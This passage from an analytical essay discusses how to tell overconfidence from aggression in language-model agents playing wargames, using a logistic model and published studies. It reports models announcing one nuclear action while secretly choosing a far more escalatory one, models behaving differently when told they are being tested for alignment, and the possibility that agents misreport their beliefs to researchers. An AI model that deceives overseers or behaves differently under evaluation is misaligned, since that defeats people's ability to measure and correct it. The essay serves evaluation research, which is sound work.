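Let *G* be the number of points the agent expects to gain by fighting instead of settling, given its own belief. In this game *G* = 100*p* − 65. A simple model of its behaviour is

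chance of attack = 1 / (1 + e^−(*k* + 0.1*G*))

This is a logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The attack rate is 50 percent when *k* + 0.1*G* is 0, and it approaches 100 percent as the sum grows and 0 as it falls. The constant *k* is the agent's disposition. The weight of 0.1, chosen here for illustration, sets how strongly the agent responds to each point it expects to gain or lose.

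An agent that believes its chance of winning is 0.80 expects to gain 15 points by fighting, but once it learns that the true chance is 0.50, it expects to lose 15 points.

| Constant | Attacks when it believes 0.80 | Attacks when it knows 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 18% |
| 2 | 97% | 62% |

Correcting the belief removes most of the attacks when the constant is 0. With a constant of 2, the agent behaves as if attacking brought it an extra 20 points, and it still attacks more often than not after the correction. A single attack rate can't distinguish overconfidence from aggression, because an agent with a constant of 3 and an accurate belief of 0.50 would attack 82 percent of the time, as often as the overconfident agent with a constant of 0.

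The weight and the constant can be worked out from two attack rates at known odds. Suppose an agent attacks 62 percent of the time when it knows its chance is 0.50, and 97 percent when it knows its chance is 0.80. The natural logarithm of the odds of attacking is about 0.5 in the first case and 3.5 in the second. It rises by 3 when *G* rises by 30 points, so the weight is 0.1. At a chance of 0.50, the weight times *G* is −1.5, so the constant must be 2 to give 0.5.

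The weight needs measuring because a low weight can look like aggression. With a weight of 0.02 and a constant of 0, the agent would attack 57 percent of the time when it believed its chance of winning was 0.80 and 43 percent when it knew it was 0.50. It would keep attacking after the correction because it chooses almost at random, even though it has no leaning towards attack. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) warn that researchers who assume a model perfectly pursues its goals may mistake its errors of reasoning for preferences.

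Their own statistical model allows for several such errors. A language model may look only one step ahead, give too little weight to later consequences, repeat its previous move or sometimes choose without regard to the payoffs. A language model that tends to pick the first option would seem aggressive if "attack" were always listed first. Researchers can deal with this by shuffling the options and giving them neutral labels.

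Questionnaires may be an unreliable way to measure a model's aggression. Abels and colleagues compared 15 standard tests of preferences, such as concern for other people's payoffs, with language models' choices in three games about shared resources and common risks. The tests did not reliably predict how the models played, but a statistical model fitted to one game did help predict choices in the others. None of the games involved war, but the results suggest estimating the constant from one conflict game and checking it in another.

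### Asking for the belief first

The men in *Dead Certain* rated a policy's chance of success after choosing it, so some of their confidence may have been a way to justify the choice. Language models may do something similar. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then let it answer again, sometimes with advice that supposedly came from another model. They showed the model its first answer in half the trials and replaced that answer with "xx" in the other half.

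Gemma changed its answer 32.5 percent of the time when that answer was hidden and 13.1 percent of the time when it was visible. When the answer was visible and the advice was blank, Gemma never changed it. Seeing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it. A model that has just ordered an attack might therefore rate its chances more highly because it can see the order.

Asking for the estimate first keeps the model from fitting it to a decision already made, but the model may then choose whatever fits its estimate. Researchers can avoid both problems by asking for the estimate and the decision in separate conversations, which would not work with people because they remember what they said. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test whether the probabilities that models state explain their decisions.

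In one study, researchers gave four versions of language models medical cases and asked for the probability that the patient had a certain condition. In a separate conversation, they asked the model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. If the stated probability is the belief behind the decision, the model's choices should shift in a consistent direction as the probability rises. And once we know the probability, also knowing the choice should not help us predict whether the patient has the condition.

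The second check could show that a model was wrongly diagnosed as aggressive. Suppose a model gives itself a 0.50 chance of winning in each of 100 wargames and attacks in half of them. If it wins 40 of the 50 games in which it attacks, and would have won only 10 of the others, its decisions must have used information about its chances that its stated estimates left out. Attacks that would look unjustified at a 0.50 chance were therefore sensible given that information.

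All 16 combinations of model and medical task failed this check, so the decisions always contained some information that the stated probabilities left out. The amount was usually modest. Adding the decision to the probability improved predictions of the patient's condition by about 15 percent on average for Llama 4 Scout, and by 5 or 6 percent for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. On the other check, the decisions clearly moved with the probabilities in nine combinations and clearly violated the expected pattern in one. Yamin and colleagues prove that these checks work for a broad class of roughly rational agents, including the logistic model. The checks can be used without knowing what the agent wants.

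There is also evidence that a model's beliefs can have little effect on its actions. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Sobotka and colleagues on games with hidden information, such as an opponent's private card. The models tracked this information internally, sometimes more accurately than they could state it, but the information influenced their moves only weakly and inconsistently. If researchers corrected such a model's estimate, its attacks might not change, but that alone wouldn't show that the model was aggressive.

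### Whose chances, and who is listening

An agent that puts its chance of winning at 0.80 may be overrating itself, or it may misunderstand the game and think that anyone in its position would probably win. Researchers can tell these apart by asking it to rate another country in exactly the same position. If it gives the other country 0.55, the difference comes from favouring itself. If it gives both 0.80, explaining the rules better may be enough to correct the estimate.

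Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, made this kind of comparison with factual questions. They showed six models a multiple-choice question with an answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right, varying only whether it appeared as the model's own or the user's. Models were more confident in the same answer when it appeared as their own. The average gap was 16 points when the researchers measured confidence by the probability the model gave to the word "true", 18 when they asked for a percentage, and 27 when the model chose on a scale from "very low" to "very high".

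Sycophancy should have had the opposite effect, making models rate the user's answers more highly. But the gap varied widely. When asked for a percentage, the larger Llama model favoured its own answers by less than 2 points and the larger Qwen model by 35. These were fairly small, freely available models answering exam questions, and it is still unknown how they would rate their prospects against an opponent.

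In a complicated wargame, researchers may not know either side's true chance of winning, but they can still detect overconfidence by checking whether the two sides' estimates add up to more than 1, as in the self-debates. This test can miss errors that cancel out. If both chances are really 0.50 and two copies of a model estimate 0.80 and 0.20, the sum is still 1. Swapping the copies' positions and averaging the estimates for each side separately would reveal a bias tied to one side.

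The total also limits how much fighting optimism can explain. In this game, two risk-neutral agents would both prefer fighting to a settlement of 45 each only if each put its chance of winning above 0.65, for a total above 1.30. If both keep attacking when their estimates add up to 1.10, at least one of them must have a reason other than optimism.

An agent's stated estimates are evidence of overconfidence only if they are sincere. An agent may exaggerate its confidence to make a rival back down, as the men in Amsterdam did when a rival could see their answers. Asking for estimates privately in some games and publicly in others tests for this. In the self-debates, the opening ratings averaged 63.5 percent when the opponent could see them, almost the same as when they were private, so there was no sign of bluffing. But those debaters had nothing to gain from bluffing, because the opponent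 could not withdraw.

In Payne's nuclear tournament, where a threat could gain an advantage, players sometimes announced one action and chose another. On the fortieth turn of one game between Claude and GPT-5.2, a player announced a show of nuclear strength rated 175 on the escalation scale but secretly chose a threat rated 850. Keeping the estimates private removes the incentive to bluff an opponent, but a model might still try to mislead the researchers. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that their checks would not catch a sufficiently sophisticated agent that deliberately misreported its beliefs.

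### Announcing the odds

In the known-odds condition, researchers tell the agent its true chance of winning before it chooses whether to attack. If the agent accepts the figure and still attacks when its chance is 0.50, the attack can't come from overestimating that chance.

An agent that is told its chance of winning may not believe it. In the self-debates, Gemini 2.0 Flash was told that its chance was 50 percent, but its first estimates averaged only 36 percent, and the average for all the models later drifted up to 57 percent. In the 100-point game, the same drift would raise the attack rate of an agent with a constant of 0 from 18 percent to 31 percent. A researcher who assumed that the agent still believed its chance was 50 percent would mistake the extra attacks for aggression. Asking the agent for its estimate again before each move would control for this.

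An agent can also repeat the odds it is told without acting on them. Researchers can check for this by announcing different odds in different games and comparing how often the agent attacks. An agent with a constant of 2 that believed the announcements would attack about 8, 62 and 97 percent of the time at odds of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80. An agent with a constant of 0 that ignored the announcements and kept believing its odds were 0.80 would attack 82 percent of the time in all three cases.

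Another control is to decide the fight by drawing a ball from an urn with 50 winning and 50 losing balls, instead of by skill. An agent may think it commands an army better than the announced odds allow for, but it has little reason to think it is good at drawing balls. If it attacks when skill decides the winner but settles when the urn does, it was probably overrating its skill. If it attacks equally often in both versions, the attacks need a different explanation.

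### Changing what is at stake

An agent that overlooks the 20-point cost of fighting can look like an aggressive one. It compares 100*p* with 45, so at known odds of 0.50 it thinks fighting would gain it 5 points, and it attacks 62 percent of the time. An aggressive agent with a constant of 2 attacks equally often. Raising the cost to 40 distinguishes the two. In the table, each agent believes its chance of winning is 0.80 until it learns it is 0.50.

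| Agent | Before it learns the odds | At known odds | At known odds, cost of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident only | 82% | 18% | 3% |
| Overconfident, with a constant of 2 | 97% | 62% | 18% |
| Overconfident, and overlooks the cost | 97% | 62% | 62% |
| Overconfident, and nearly random (weight of 0.02) | 57% | 43% | 33% |

Researchers comparing agents that attack with agents that settle should also keep the cost of attacking the same, since the cost hypothesis from *Dead Certain* implies that agents need more confidence to launch a costlier attack.

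Changing the prize helps when researchers don't trust what an agent states. They can raise the settlement until the agent attacks only half the time. For an agent with a constant of 0 that believes its chance is 0.80, this happens at 60 points. It also happens at 60 for an agent that correctly believes 0.50 and has a constant of 3. If the prize doubles to 200, the overconfident agent will hold out for 140 and the aggressive one for only 110. An overestimate of 0.30 is worth 30 points when the prize is 100 and 60 when it is 200, whereas the aggressive agent's extra reason to attack stays at 30. (It might not stay fixed in practice, since an agent could enjoy winning a large war more than winning a small one.)

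An agent may also attack at known odds because it likes risk. Fighting leaves it with 80 points if it wins and −20 if it loses, and some agents might prefer that gamble to a certain 45. To control for this, the experimenter can offer the same gamble as a lottery, with no opponent and no mention of war. An agent that takes the lottery as often as it attacks likes risk, while one that attacks but refuses the lottery must have some other reason for fighting.

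Barkan and colleagues estimated their software contractors' taste for risk from the jobs they accepted. A contractor should be indifferent between accepting and declining a job when its estimated chance of success is exactly at its threshold for accepting. Suppose a model that has earned nothing so far can win or lose a dollar on a job, and accepts only if it puts its chance of success above 60 percent. If gaining a dollar is worth 1 to it and losing a dollar is worth −*x*, then 0.6 − 0.4*x* = 0, so *x* is 1.5 and a loss counts one and a half times as much as a gain. Repeating this for each amount a model might have won or lost so far shows how it values money across the whole range.

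Every model was averse to risk at every level of profit. If models are equally cautious in war, a taste for gambling probably doesn't explain their attacks, and their caution may even hide some aggression by offsetting it. But most models became less cautious once they had lost more than two dollars. A country losing a war might do the same, so the lottery should also be given to agents that are already behind.

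Fear can make settling seem worth less than 45 points. Suppose an agent thinks there is an even chance that its rival will break the settlement and attack, leaving the agent with 10 points. Settling is then worth 27.5 points on average, less than the 30 the agent can expect from fighting at even odds. Models often gave pre-emption as their reason for attacking in Chupilkin's two-player game. Researchers can remove this motive by taking away the rival's ability to attack, as the one-button version of the button game did, and telling the agent that the settlement is certain to hold.

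An instruction to win can also change the payoffs. If a model treats "you must defeat your opponent" as making victory worth another 40 points, fighting at even odds is worth 50 points and the model should attack, but only because it is following its instructions. In *Age of LLM*, rushing to launch a nuclear weapon was the dominant strategy. Ricci notes that the prompt told models to pursue victory actively, and thinks the rules for secret, simultaneous launches explain much of the pattern. To control for the effect of instructions, researchers can run the same game with different goals, such as winning, scoring as many points as possible, or no stated goal. The instruction to maximise points fits the 100-point game best because it matches the payoffs used to calculate *G*.

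Even after all these controls, the constant is only what they leave unexplained. A large constant is better evidence of aggression if it stays large when the wording, payoffs and story change.

### When the model knows it is being tested

*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) shows that even a measurement made with these controls might not hold outside the experiment. Chupilkin had 20 models from 13 developers, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, imagine leading a country and decide whether to launch a full-scale war to make another government change its policy. The prompt listed analysts' forecasts, each either low or high, for the probability of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost.

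These make 32 possible scenarios. Each model rated its willingness to start the war from 0 to 100, ten times for each scenario. It also rated each scenario another ten times with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the start of the prompt. That made 12,800 ratings in all.

The extra sentence cut average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3, a fall of 13.4 points. Willingness fell in all 20 models. It fell least in Gemini 3.5 Flash, by 5.4 points, and dropped from 26.8 to almost zero in Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

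The models also weighed the forecasts differently. The table shows how much a model's ratings changed, in standard deviations, when each forecast went from low to high. Models were more willing to start the war when forecast success or support was higher, and less willing when any of the other three forecasts was higher.

| Forecast | Effect without the sentence | Effect with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
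| Probability of success | 1.14 | 0.79 |
| Civilian victims | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Domestic support | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Military victims | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Economic cost | 0.29 | 0.08 |

The probability of success had the most weight for 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian victims had the most weight for 12 of them when it was included. This was mainly because the models gave less weight to success and support. They also gave less weight to soldiers' lives and money, and the small increase for civilian victims could easily be chance.

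The ratings without the sentence are useful evidence on the effect of optimism. Chupilkin assigned the forecast of success at random, so a model's wish for war could not have produced a high forecast. Models were much more willing to fight when analysts told them they would probably succeed. However, Chupilkin did not ask the models for their own estimates of the chance of success, and "high" could mean 60 percent to one model and 95 percent to another.

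For the logistic model, the result means that both the constant and the weight can depend on whether a model thinks it is under test. Take the agent with a constant of 2, which attacked 97 percent of the time before the correction and 62 percent after it. Suppose that mentioning a test lowers its constant to 0 and its weight from 0.1 to 0.07, roughly in proportion to the drop in the effect of success. It will now attack 74 percent of the time before the correction and 26 percent after it. Those figures are close to the 82 and 18 percent of an agent that is only overconfident, so the researchers would conclude that better information had solved the problem. (This is an analogy, since the models in the study gave ratings and did not choose between attacking and settling.)

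The known-odds test is especially prone to this problem. Few real commanders are told that their chance of victory is exactly 50 percent, so stating that figure may suggest that the scenario is an experiment. Researchers could instead put the figure in a realistic intelligence report. Chupilkin recommends comparing open tests with less obvious ones, and reporting both a model's average answer and how its answers change when the facts change.

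He tested only one, unusually direct, sentence, so the study can't show whether "tested", "alignment" or "values" caused the effect. He also stresses that the result is not evidence of deception. A model might read the sentence as an instruction to put human values first, and follow it. But whatever the reason, a researcher can't rely on tests that include the sentence to learn how the model will behave without it.

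### Why the remedy differs

Correcting an agent's belief prevents only the attacks which that belief causes. The agent with a constant of 2 still attacks 62 percent of the time when it has perfect information. Reducing that to 18 percent without changing the agent would require raising the settlement from 45 to 65 or doubling the cost of fighting. Developers could instead change the agent's disposition, for instance by further training, or remove its power to order an attack. Yamin and colleagues make the same distinction for a medical assistant that fails to ask patients follow-up questions. It may be too sure of its diagnosis, or it may think that questions are a burden, and its developers need to know which before they can fix it.

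An overconfident agent may not learn to judge its chances better from ordinary experience. Barkan and colleagues told their contractors that each failed job was a sign of overconfidence, yet they all kept overestimating their chances, even those that learned to accept fewer jobs. A general that has lost several battles might likewise start fewer wars while still overrating its chances in each. Telling an agent its odds is a stronger correction than letting it fail, but outside an experiment this is only possible if someone knows the odds.

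Models differ in how confident they are in their own answers and in a user's, which suggests an easier way to correct overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that presenting a model's answer as the user's made the model's confidence more accurate, with no retraining. A military planner could ask a model to rate an unnamed country's chances and use that figure in place of the model's estimate for its own side, though this would not correct a constant of 2.

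Adding a sentence about human values to every prompt might lower the constant, since models given such a sentence were less willing to start a war. But the improvement could disappear if the sentence were removed, and those models' decisions also depended less on whether the war would succeed. A model prompted this way might be less likely to start a war it could win, but also less responsive to evidence that it was about to lose one.

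Correcting an agent's beliefs can make it attack more often. An agent with a constant of 0 that believes its chance of winning is 0.50 will attack 18 percent of the time. If its true chance is 0.80, correcting the belief raises the rate to 82 percent. Accurate beliefs also let an aggressive agent choose the fights it is likely to win. Barkan and colleagues make a similar point about cyberattacks, where a failed attempt can lead to detection, so an agent that can predict when it will fail is more useful to an attacker. They think overconfidence currently limits some of the dangers from misaligned models. If so, correcting an aggressive model's beliefs before making it less aggressive could make it more dangerous.
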